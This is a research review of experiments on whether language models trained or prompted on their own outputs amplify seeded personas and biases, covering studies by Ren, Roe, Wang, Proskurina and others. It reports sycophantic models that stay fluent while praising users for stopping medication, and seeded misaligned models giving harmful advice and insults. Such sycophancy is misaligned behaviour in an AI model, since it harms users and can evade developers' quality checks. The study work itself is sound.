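Ren and colleagues connect the proposition to language models by arguing that a model with examples in its prompt behaves as if it picked the most probable hypothesis and then generated text from it. This argument needs enough examples to make one hypothesis far more probable than the others. But with that many examples, the most probable hypothesis is the one that generated them, and the prior has little influence. The argument is therefore weakest when there are few examples, which is when the exaggeration should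 be strongest.

The first experiment used a puzzle about which objects switch on a light. The model inferred a rule from a few examples, wrote new examples from the rule, then inferred a rule from those. Each rule marked each of five objects as on, off or undetermined, so there were 243 possible rules. The model's probabilities concentrated on fewer and fewer rules over the generations, and faster at lower temperatures.

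Ren and colleagues could not measure the model's prior directly, because the task needs at least one example, so they introduced a bias. They renamed one object "screen" and told the model, with six different strengths of hint, to turn off the screen after the experiment. This made rules with the screen marked "off" more probable. When the examples gave only weak evidence, five of the six chains ended up assigning almost all the probability to rules with the screen off. Stronger evidence made the bias harder to amplify. This is good evidence that a preference present in every generation can override the data, though here the preference came from an instruction the experimenters repeated each time.

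Without an interaction phase, a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2024 ended with rules that correctly predicted an average of 5.6 of the 8 original examples, and no run produced a rule that both predicted all eight and had the planted bias. When an external program checked the rules in an interaction phase, the average rose to 7.4, and 55 per cent of runs met both conditions. When the model checked its own rules, the figures were 6.6 and 35 per cent. Self-checking was less reliable for Claude 3 Haiku, whose success rate on both conditions fell from 30 to 15 per cent.

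The second experiment comes closer to testing the influence of the data against that of the learner's habits. Ren and colleagues gave a model 20 acronyms with the words they stood for. The model wrote 20 more, then used its own output as the examples for the next round. The researchers counted an acronym as common if it was among the roughly 60,000 most frequent English words, and they varied how many of the first 20 were common. In one version, a filter passed only uncommon acronyms on to the next round.

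| Common acronyms at the start | At the end, imitation only | At the end, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.8% | 21.9% |
| 20% | 93.5% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 92.5% | 45.0% |
| 40% | 97.5% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 96.3% | 50.0% |

Under imitation alone, the share of common acronyms rose in all five cases, and in three of them the examples went from mostly uncommon to mostly common. The examples thus moved away from the character of the starting data, which is the opposite of what the amplification argument predicts. With the filter, the average share rose only from 30 to 35 per cent.

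It is less clear whether the loop exaggerated anything. Ren and colleagues relied on earlier research for the preference for common words and did not measure how often this model writes common acronyms unprompted. If it does so 95 per cent of the time, the results could show samplers returning to a strong prior rather than exaggerating it. Starting a chain with a share of common acronyms above the model's usual level would have helped to separate the two explanations, but no chain began that way.

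Ren and colleagues' last experiment did change the weights. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with on-policy DPO. In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a second language model ranks them for helpfulness. The first model is then trained to prefer the best answer over the worst, and the updated model writes the next batch. Answers grew steadily longer, until they were much longer than those of both the starting model and a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the ranking model was told to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the answers remained helpful. A much stricter demand for brevity made them less helpful.

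Ren and colleagues interpret this as an amplified bias towards length. But the ranking model may have ranked long answers higher, and changing its instructions changed the outcome. The experiment had no version that trained on unranked answers, so it can't show how much of the growth came from the learner's prior. The experiment is also a continued loop, so it does not meet the proposition's condition that all generations share a prior.

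### Which persona these models favour

In this literature, "amplification" means that a hypothesis becomes more common than its prior would suggest, whereas the amplification argument about self-training depends on a trait rising above its starting level. In the two-persona example, the starting persona becomes less common. A falls from 1.00 to 0.30 or 0.10 in a chain that starts with A, and B falls from 1.00 to 0.70 or 0.90 in a chain that starts with B. Maximizers make B more common than its prior regardless of which persona wrote the first data.

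In a restarted loop, the initial model's habits before seeding act as the prior. If seeding made an ordinary model unusually gloomy, the two-persona chains predict that the gloom will eventually fade. They predict that a trait will grow only if the initial model already shows it more strongly than the data do, or if learners exaggerate a tendency that the initial model and the data share. Having people choose among the outputs adds selection, which changes the prediction.

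### Fine-tuning as sampling or maximizing

Fine-tuning partly resembles both kinds of learner. It produces a single set of weights, and Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent in neural networks as picking the most probable hypothesis. But a fine-tuned model can represent several personas and blend their predictions when it writes. The theorem for samplers also covers learners who average over hypotheses in this way, as long as each learner generates all the next learner's data jointly from a single blend weighted by the posterior.

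A language model does not quite satisfy that last condition, because it can be gloomy in one text and cheerful in the next. A hypothesis about a large training set is therefore closer to "60 per cent of the texts are gloomy" than to "the author is gloomy". A percentage can change by small amounts, so even a weak prior could shift it a little in each generation. However, a sample of 10,000 texts is enough to estimate a share of 60 per cent to within about one percentage point, so the prior can have little effect.

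Ren and colleagues accept that fine-tuning usually breaks the Bayesian assumption, because developers tend to stop before the model has fully learned its data. They argue that the theory still applies roughly, since all the common fine-tuning methods make the predecessor's outputs more probable. But making those outputs more probable can't be enough to produce exaggeration, because a sampling learner also does this on average, and a chain of sampling learners only returns to the prior.

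Early stopping can produce a similar return to the prior through a simpler mechanism. Suppose the initial model has a gloom score of 20, the seed model has 40, and each round of training moves a fresh copy of the initial model nine tenths of the way to the level in its data. The scores are then 40, 38, 36.2, 34.6, 33.1 and so on towards 20. The gloom is never exaggerated, and this mechanism doesn't require the learner to sample or maximize over personas.

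A continued loop removes that pull because the data are already at the model's own level, so the score stays at 40 apart from noise. In Bayesian terms, each learner's posterior becomes the next learner's prior, so the convergence theorem no longer applies.

Suppose the first learner sees two marked statements, which raise its belief in persona A from 0.30 to 0.87. In a restarted chain of samplers, the probability of A falls back to 0.30. In a continued chain, each learner keeps its predecessor's belief and updates it on data drawn from that belief, as a model does when it conditions on its own words within a single text. The average belief in A across runs stays at 0.87, but 87 per cent of runs eventually settle on A and the other 13 per cent on persona B.

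If learners in the continued chain instead write as whichever persona they consider more likely, 94 per cent of runs lock into A, and the average belief in A rises from 0.87 to 0.94. Persona A, which supplied the seed data, gains even though the original prior favoured B. This happens only if each learner passes its belief to the next and writes only as the persona it considers more likely, so the gain disappears with exact sampling.

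## Loops that leave the weights unchanged

In the mathematical models, a restarted chain moves towards whatever its learners already favour. This matters for language models only if they favour some characters over others. Researchers can look for such preferences without changing a model's weights, by repeatedly feeding its output back to it as input and checking whether chains with very different starting points end at the same attractor.

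These loops differ in how much text they carry forward. In some, the model receives only the latest text at each step, much as in a restarted loop. In a conversation between two copies of a model, every reply builds on all the earlier ones, so a chance remark in the second turn can still affect the twentieth.

### Guessing games

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) gave GPT-4 a man's present age and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then picked a random age between 1 and that prediction, and GPT-4 made a new prediction for a man of that age. Each answer depends partly on the age in the prompt and partly on what GPT-4 expects of lifespans in general. Chains of sampling learners converge to their prior, according to a theorem, so with repetition the answers should come to reflect GPT-4's general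 expectations rather than the ages in the prompts. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for this kind of task.

The task about genes had the most varied starting points. GPT-4 estimated how strongly a protein, and other causes in the background, affected a gene's activity. The chains began from four combinations of weak and strong effects, and the distribution of answers settled by the seventh or eighth round. It was much like the distribution from earlier experiments with people. It also predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions, though only slightly better than assuming all strengths were equally likely (a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85 for causes that promote an effect, and 0.79 against 0.72 for causes that prevent it). In this task, the end point seems to have depended on the model rather than the starting point.

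The result for coin tosses is harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw ten tosses and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and a program used that estimate to generate the next ten. The estimates clustered near 0 and 1, which Zhu and Griffiths take to be GPT-4's prior. But a learner with no preference, which just reported the share of heads it saw, would produce a similar pattern. Once it saw ten heads, it would report 100 per cent, and every later toss would be heads. More than half of such chains would get stuck at 0 or 1 within 12 rounds, and a chain that began at 0.3 would have a 30 per cent chance of ending at all heads. The starting point would still affect the outcome under this kind of drift, so sorting the final estimates by starting point would help to tell the two explanations apart.

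None of these tasks involves a persona, and GPT-4 never wrote the data for the next round itself.

### Retelling a text

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) started chains from 20 human-written texts and had a model write each later text from the one before it. Each chain ran for 50 steps with the same instruction throughout: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers ran five chains for each combination of text, instruction and model, using six models, and scored the results for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

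To find attractors, they fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

final score = I + s × initial score

An attractor's position is the score that the chain leaves unchanged, I / (1 − s), and its strength is 1 − s. If I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, the attractor is at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A text that starts at 0 then ends at 0.4, and one that starts at 1 ends at 0.6.

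Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor by this definition, but the definition is loose because it only requires s to be below 1. Even an s of zero shows only that the initial score no longer predicts the final one, which would also be true if the chains had scattered at random. The spread of the final scores therefore matters too. Toxicity clearly converged, since its scores quickly fell to a narrow peak near zero. Positivity in the two Llama 3 models did not converge on a single value, because the texts ended in two clusters, and a single fitted position could fall in the gap between them.

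Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. This fits Roe and colleagues' observation that a trait can grow more under open-ended prompts. The direction of change also varied by model. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, and longer with Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4o-mini. The result of one retelling did not reliably predict the outcome of many. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B after one retelling, but after nine, Llama3-8B's was much less toxic.

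Perez and colleagues did not give the models a seed persona, so the nearest equivalent is the original author's voice. A hostile voice did not last. The final text depended on the combination of model and instruction, and the original text had more influence on it when the models were told to preserve the original meaning.

### Models that write their own system prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before a conversation, often including a description of who the assistant is. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared no further change was needed. After each change, it left a note for the next version. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

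Stroganov used three kinds of instruction. "Freedom" set no goal, "improvement" asked for a better version of the model, and "happiness" asked for a happier one. Stroganov ran each model three times with each kind of instruction, for 54 runs in total, and calls a run converged if the model declared that it was finished.

| Model | Converged runs, out of 9 | Drafts rejected | How the final happiness prompts described the model |
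|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 (100%) | 72% | Claude, or an AI, with a short list of values |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 (100%) | 68% | No mention of being an AI; one prompt was eight words long |
| Grok-4 | 6 (67%) | 18% | Grok in two runs, an unnamed AI of "serene joy" in the third |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 (44%) | 16% | An AI with a long list of permissions to feel content |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 (22%) | 44% | A different named persona in each run |
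| GPT-4o | 1 (11%) | 4% | A joyful "I" in two runs, a joyful "digital being" in the third |

When a model declares its work complete, it has decided to stop, which is different from reaching an attractor. Grok-4 never stopped in its three improvement runs, but in two of them its prompts had almost stopped changing by the tenth round. One round added only the words "health literacy", which the model described as a genuine step forward. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model still did not stop. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, while about 30 per cent of the distinct words in each were new. The convergence rates therefore reflect how readily a model judges its work complete more than whether it has a favoured persona.

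The stated values are better evidence. Stroganov checked each final prompt for 14 families of words, such as those for honesty, curiosity and playfulness. The overlap between two prompts was the number of families they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. It averaged 0.59 between runs of the same model and 0.48 between runs of different models. Shuffling the model labels gave an average of 0.49, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it is small. Most of the overlap was common to all the models. GPT-5.1 was the most consistent, at 0.77, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the least, at 0.28, partly because some of its happiness prompts contained so few words.

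Stroganov also asked the bare models, with no system prompt, to describe their values. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available. For each of the other five models, the final prompts overlapped more with that model's own answers than with the other models' answers, by margins of 0.03 (Grok-4) to 0.17 (GPT-4o). Large margins were unlikely because a typical answer already touched on 11 to 13 of the 14 families. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, and were present from the first prompt it wrote. The models seem to have written down values they already expressed, and the loop doesn't seem to have made those values any stronger.

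The happiness runs produced more striking characters. Gemini-3 Pro gave itself a series of names, including the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, and each new persona began by criticising the last. In one run the main personas came back every four or five rounds, so any attractor in this loop would be a cycle rather than a single character. GPT-4o began by noting that an AI does not experience emotions as humans do, but by the twentieth round one of its prompts opened "In the boundless dance of existence, I find deep joy". No model pursued happiness in the freedom runs, so these characters depended on the instruction as well as the model.

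Every run began from an empty prompt, so the runs can't show whether the loop keeps or changes a starting persona. All three ended similarly, which suggests a tendency of the model, but the same would happen if the loop preserved whatever the model wrote first. Starting some runs with a pessimistic persona prompt would be a much better test.

The study also mostly measures the content of the prompts. In its one check on behaviour, Stroganov took changes from the improvement runs and had five of the models answer test questions under the old and new prompts. Each model then judged its own two answers blind, in both orders. GPT-4o's verdict flipped with the order in all 20 comparisons, so it could not reliably tell the answers apart despite the rewriting. In GPT-5.1's 18 comparisons, the older prompt won eight and the newer one three. A persona in a prompt could therefore change a great deal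 without much effect on the answers, which are what a self-training loop passes on.

### Two copies in conversation

In pre-release tests reported in the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emojis or near-silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

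The system card's figure of 90 per cent covers only the early turn to philosophy, though people often apply it to the whole progression. Anthropic gives no exact rate for the blissful ending of these open conversations. Its word counts from 200 of them give some idea of the tone. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, an average of 96 times, and "eternal" appeared in all but one.

Nearly all of these conversations began with similar friendly greetings, so they are weak evidence on whether the opening matters. Anthropic's automated safety tests started in more varied ways, because they gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13 per cent still reached the blissful state within 50 turns, including one that began with plans for a criminal network. The model's tendency towards this state was therefore sometimes strong enough to overcome a very different start.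 Length also mattered, because when the two copies could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before any spiritual themes appeared.

Later versions of Claude tended toward other topics. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on a later Anthropic system card, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of seven Claude models. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 per cent of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (about 35 per cent). Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly discussed the conversation itself (50 per cent), and the leading topic for Claude Opus 4.6 was "performativity" (46 per cent). The lower figure for Opus 4 need not contradict the original one, since a conversation can discuss consciousness at length without having it as the main topic. But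 the rerun makes it unlikely that language models, or even Claude models, generally converge on mysticism.

Other developers' models have their own habits. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to start engineering something. One pair drafted repeated versions of a "Growth Contract", each asking the other for personal details that neither had. Small differences in the set-up may affect these results. A reader of the post noticed that copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to treat the conversation as one between two AIs from the start, and asked whether the experiment had really used the system prompt it described. If the opening tells two models that they are AIs talking to each other, a conversation about AI is less surprising.

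*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) controlled the opening more carefully. Seven models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one side in favour and the other against. Ko and Geiping turned each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies began in a region shared with the other models and then moved towards a region of its own. The same happened when both speakers had a neutral role. Selected debates ended in similar places when repeated.

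The numerical evidence for separate regions is weaker than it looks. Ko and Geiping divided the average squared distance between a model's final replies and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own final replies. The distance already includes that spread, so the score cannot fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. Ko and Geiping nevertheless read scores above 1, which every model had, as a sign of separation. Four of the eight models scored between 1.50 and 1.84, so their regions may overlap considerably with a neighbour's.

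When two different models debated, they usually moved towards each other, but unequally. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed little and drew its partners towards its own manner, including its habit of commenting on the discussion, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The end point depended on whose text the model was reading as well as on the model itself, which self-conversations cannot show.

### From a fixed model to a trained one

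In all these loops, the change exists only in the text and disappears when the text is removed. Such a loop may show what a model's outputs tend to drift towards, but it can't establish that training would move the model there.

One reason is that the training data may never include the behavior that appears late in a conversation. Claude's spiritual themes, including its use of Sanskrit, appeared late in long conversations between copies. A self-training loop built on single answers to requests for advice would end each conversation after the first reply, so the next model would have no examples of these themes to imitate. If a developer trained on whole 30-turn conversations instead, the data would include many examples, and the next model might raise these themes from the start of a conversation.

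Retelling and training loops also differ in their number of steps. If each retelling removed 5 per cent of the remaining distance between a text and the model's favoured style, 50 retellings would remove 92 per cent of the original distance. Four generations of training with the same pull would remove only 19 per cent. The pull may also differ, because a pooled training set can outweigh a habit that easily reshapes a single text.

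Training can also shift a model's attractors. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning and found that it had shifted their attractors for length and difficulty. An attractor found in the initial model therefore stays relevant throughout a restarted loop, but it may not in a continued loop, where the first update already changes the model.

Fixed-weight loops can provide a testable prediction. If the states a model tends towards in these loops also govern how training changes it, a seed persona close to one of those states should grow or persist, while a distant one should fade. Roe and colleagues tested a "bliss" trait in loops that updated the weights, along with traits such as hopelessness that have not been comparably documented in self-conversation.

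## Experiments that train models on their own unselected outputs

Training a model on everything it writes, with no filter or judge to favour some outputs, is the most direct test of the amplification argument, because selection cannot explain any growth in the persona. Roe and colleagues ran the widest range of such loops, and in most of them the trait stayed level or faded. Their title calls the process "mostly idempotent", a mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated. However, two studies of smaller models found that bias increased.

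### Seven seeded traits

Roe and colleagues seeded each model with one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, luckiness, bliss, misanthropy, misalignment (harmful advice presented as help) or pessimism about shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA. Many of the seed examples are extreme. The blissful assistant tells a lonely user that "the Spiral sees all", and the sycophantic one says that replacing all your books with rocks is a genius move.

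Two of the scores cover more than the seed examples do. The misaligned examples contain reckless financial advice, but the test questions are about topics such as a lost wallet or a neighbour who takes someone's parking space. The NVIDIA examples contain warnings against one company's shares, but the judge also scored general caution in answers about road trips and houseplants. Roe and colleagues thought a view of a single company was too narrow to last for many generations.

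The chat experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these loops were restarted ones. A loop counted as showing a rise if its score on the trait's 12 questions reached the 15-point threshold.

The experiments varied the number of seed examples and the number of answers per generation. To choose the numbers of seed examples, Roe and colleagues searched for the smallest sets that took the seed model's score past 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80. These sets differed very little in size. In one case, 14 examples of the hopeless persona took the score past 5, 16 took it past 40 and 18 took it past 80. So a couple of examples can determine whether a model has a persona at all.

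### Results for chat answers

The rises were fragile. The lucky persona's score rose with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per generation, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Two more lucky examples should have helped if the loop simply strengthened whatever persona it started with.

Hopelessness scores followed a similar pattern, with larger swings. The ordinary models scored about 2 (Qwen) and 4.5 (Llama). Some Qwen loops with 14, 16 or 20 seed examples and some Llama loops with 18, 20 or 22 rose to scores ranging from 83 to at least 99. Loops with neighbouring numbers of seed examples fell back to the ordinary level. Sycophancy started higher, at about 20 to 23, and also rose strongly for a few combinations of seed examples and sample size.

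Larger samples made the loops much steadier. With 250 or 1,000 answers per generation, the bliss score stayed roughly level. With enough seed examples, bliss persisted for at least 20 generations without growing. This fits the mathematical models, in which each generation copies the previous one more faithfully when it trains on more data.

Sampling noise may explain many of the rises. The average of 40 answers has five times the random error of the average of 1,000, and the steep response to a few extra hopeless examples suggests that small changes in the data can cause large changes in the model. A batch that was slightly gloomier than usual by chance could therefore produce a much gloomier model, which would then write a gloomier batch. With a different batch, the same process could equally well remove the trait.

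### Results for documents

Roe and colleagues used four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters for the loops that trained on whole documents. In these loops, they tested only the bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA traits, because the other traits made little sense outside a conversation.

Of 270 document loops, 12 (about 4 per cent) met the criterion for a rise: five for bliss, five for the NVIDIA trait and two for misalignment. Whether that is more than chance would produce depends on how much scores fluctuate in loops where the trait has no tendency to grow.

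Sample size also mattered in the document loops. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment rose in some loops with 30 documents per generation, but stayed level or faded with 50. But the increases in the document loops were somewhat less fragile than those in the chat loops. When Roe and colleagues changed the learning rate and the number of examples per training step, the traits faded in most of the document loops but still rose in several.

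These loops are many orders of magnitude smaller than real pre-training. Roe and colleagues found that using 10 to 100 times as many examples had little further effect, but they caution that this may not hold at the scale of pre-training. They also tested only two model families, Qwen3 and Llama 3, and their chat experiments used only single-turn prompts. But their training sets contained only model output, which should have made it easier for a trait to grow than in a real web crawl, where most pages are still free of AI text.

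### Repeating the loops that rose

The strongest evidence against a general tendency to amplify comes from repeated runs. Roe and colleagues took settings in which a chat loop had shown a rise and ran each one ten more times with new random seeds, which fix the chance choices in sampling and training. They did one set of ten runs per setting with the original seed model and another with a seed model they retrained from scratch.

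With the original seed model, one lucky setting rose in none of its ten repeats, and one sycophancy setting rose in five. After retraining, neither rose in any repeat. The table combines two to four settings for most traits.

| Trait, restarted loops | Rises with the original seed model | Rises with a retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
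| Luckiness | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

With a further set of continued loops, the totals are 43 of 170 and 1 of 170.

The first column is already evidence against a general rule that self-training amplifies the persona. These settings were the most promising ones available, because each had produced a rise once, yet most repeats did not show another. Hopelessness was the exception, with a rise in two thirds of its repeats, so certain hopeless seed models seem to grow gloomier fairly reliably.

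The second column is harder to interpret, even though it looks more decisive. Because the response to seed examples is so steep, many of the retrained models never acquired the trait, and Roe and colleagues point out that these models had no trait to amplify. The column therefore shows that seeding was unreliable, but not what would happen to a new seed model as hopeless as the original. To find out, they could have retrained seed models until several reached the same starting score, then run a loop from each.

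In the replications, bliss rose in only 2 of 40 repeats with the original seed model, far less often than hopelessness did. This is at most weak evidence against the prediction that personas close to a model's favoured conversational states should persist, because the blissful conversations came from Claude and nobody has shown that these Qwen and Llama models share the tendency.

### When a trait rises and the text falls apart

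The lucky loop that ended in repeated emojis became less coherent as its luckiness score rose. One answer opened with "Ah, the golden thread!" and listed symbols of luck without giving any advice.

The hopeless loops degenerated too. Llama repeated apologies ("I'm sorry, I'm sorry...") and accounts of exhaustion, and Qwen repeated single tokens or echoed the question. In the document loops, the misaligned model's sentences stayed roughly grammatical but became short and repetitive, and most were insults aimed at the reader.

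Ordinary perplexity can miss this kind of failure because a model that has already repeated a phrase twenty times assigns a high probability to the next repetition. Roe and colleagues therefore also measured how improbable short slices of the output were without the preceding text, along with sentence length and the share of characters that were emojis.

The researchers regard the loss of coherence as a natural deterrent, because a model whose output degenerates into emojis is useless. That seems right for luckiness and hopelessness, but it is less reassuring for sycophancy. The amplified sycophantic models repeated a template ("You're not just X, you're Y") but stayed superficially fluent while praising people for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only for broken text could miss this behavior.

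### Political bias in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found a steadier rise. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on 1,518 American political news articles, 506 each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. GPT-2 then wrote its own version of every article. They trained the next generation on those versions and repeated the process for ten generations.

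For each new article, the model read the headline and then successive 64-token blocks of the original, writing 64 tokens after each block. Wang and colleagues joined these continuations to form the article. The human articles therefore influenced the writing in every generation, although the next model trained only on the continuations. A second model classified the generated articles as left, centre or right.

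Before fine-tuning, the classifier put 46.8 per cent of GPT-2's articles on the right and 47.9 per cent in the centre, which leaves about 5 per cent on the left. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7 per cent. That share grew to 67.6 per cent by the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35 per cent throughout the synthetic generations, so almost all of the right's gain over those generations came from a fall in the left-leaning share.

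Deterministic generation is a likely explanation for the shift. Wang and colleagues used it for reproducibility, and it works much like sampling at a temperature of zero. If a right-leaning phrase is slightly more probable than the alternatives, the model always chooses it, and the next model is trained on text that overuses it. If so, the loop strengthened whatever was already most probable, and ordinary sampling might have produced a much smaller shift.

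The measurement is also uncertain, because the classifier may be less reliable on the increasingly repetitive text that later generations of GPT-2 wrote. On human articles, its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.92 out of 1. A close reading of one article suggests that the shift was at least partly real. The article began as a left-leaning piece on why Donald Trump would find it hard to retreat on immigration, and successive versions increasingly portrayed his policies as strong and effective.

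In a second series, GPT-2 first trained only on centrist articles, and this time the bias towards the centre grew. This fits the amplification argument better, because the starting data influenced which leaning grew. But the test isn't clean, because the ordinary GPT-2 already wrote centrist articles almost half the time.

Wang and colleagues also argue that growing bias and model collapse are separate processes. Their best evidence is that bias kept growing even when a remedy controlled collapse, which they report in the version of the paper published in December 2025. In the first version, they had reported that two remedies prevented both collapse and the growth in bias.

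Their analysis of individual neurons (small computing units in the network) adds less. They compared 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and looked for neurons whose changes tracked changes in bias or in text quality. The two groups of neurons had little overlap. But they tested 9,216 neurons at a 5 per cent significance threshold, which would flag about 460 for each outcome by chance alone, and two chance groups of that size would also have little overlap.

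### Gender bias and a human-only control

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) included a control missing from most studies of this kind, a model trained repeatedly on human text. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, and 27,752 short biographies spread evenly over 28 professions.

All the loops began with one round of training on the human biographies. The model then wrote new biographies by one of two methods. In the first, it completed a human biography from its first 30 tokens, so on average only about half of each training text was synthetic. In the second, it read three human biographies and wrote a new one for a given profession. Proskurina and colleagues ran both restarted and continued loops with each method.

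To measure bias, they showed the model a human biography and asked it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, they subtracted the model's success rate for women from its rate for men. They then squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root to get a single gap in percentage points.

| Training after the first human round | First human round | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
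|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Restarted, human openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Continued, human openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Continued, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |

Repeated training alone can't explain the wider gap, because more rounds on human text narrowed it slightly in the control. Training on model-written text widened it in every series. But in the restarted loop with human openings, the whole increase came in the first generation, and the gap then fluctuated around the new level. A single switch from human to synthetic data would explain that pattern without any feedback between generations.

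Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows more slowly and less consistently in restarted loops. That holds for the loops with human openings, but not for those with three examples, where the restarted loop ended with a gap of 18.9 and the continued one with a gap of 13.5, close to where it began. By then the continued model had fallen to 24.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25. Its gap may have narrowed because the model was getting worse at the task for everyone.

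The single figure also doesn't show which way the gap moved for each profession. In the continued loop with human openings, the gap in recognizing attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points in favour of men, and the gap for nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8 points in favour of women. Both changes strengthened familiar stereotypes. But across the 28 professions, 14 gaps grew in their original direction, 13 moved the other way and one stayed at zero. For the profession "model", the gap went from 21 points in favour of women to 24 in favour of men in a single generation.

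The overall gap is calculated from squared differences, so changes in any direction tend to raise it. Changes as large as those in this loop would have raised it from 13.2 to about 17.7 even if they had been unrelated to the original gaps, and it actually rose to 19.4. Some of the increase therefore reflects stronger stereotypes, concentrated in a few professions, but much of it would have appeared if the synthetic data had only made the model more erratic.

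Results on other measures were also mixed. In the same loop, bias on SoFA, a benchmark of gendered stereotypes, roughly doubled, from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which compares a stereotypical sentence with a near-identical alternative, the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotype fell from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent.

Proskurina and colleagues describe rising bias as a warning that appears before ordinary signs of collapse. In the first generation of this loop, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed, which supports their claim. By the fifth generation, MMLU had fallen from 42.1 to 32.1, but it also fell to 34.6 in the human-only control, so the decline is not specific to synthetic text.

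### Training on self-description

Training a model on text it writes about its own character might strengthen a persona more effectively than training it on its ordinary answers. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) tested one round of this training with 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and misaligned ones, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Maiya and colleagues first used DPO to teach each model its persona. The chosen answers came from a larger model that had a written description of that persona. Each trained model then produced 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned each model on all 12,000 of its texts.

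To see whether this helped, they began a conversation with an answer from the ordinary model, which had no special persona, and then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". A separate classifier tried to identify the persona in the trained model's reply.

| Model | F1 after the first stage | F1 after training on self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
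| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The extra stage clearly made the characters more persistent and more robust to a prompt telling the model to stop role-playing. Unlike the amplified traits in Roe and colleagues' loops, the characters did not become less coherent. A judge model rated the final model's answers more coherent than the first-stage model's in 75 to 88 per cent of comparisons.

But a persona can become easier to recognize in the second turn without becoming more extreme. The sarcastic model may just have been sarcastic more often. The new data also included long conversations, so some of the improvement may come from practice at staying in character over several turns. The experiment didn't compare this data with an equal amount of text from the teacher, so it doesn't show whether it mattered that the model wrote the data itself. It also ran only one round, and a second set of reflections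 might add nothing.

The result does fit the idea that self-training can spread a persona from one kind of prompt to another. A model that has learned to answer questions sarcastically may describe itself as a sarcastic assistant, and training on that description could make it sarcastic in new situations.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so no comparison between them isolates a single cause.

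| Study | Weights in the model | Origin of the trait | Texts per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues | 1 to 70 billion | Seeded | Tens to 1,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | About 0.1 billion | Present after pre-training | 1,518 |
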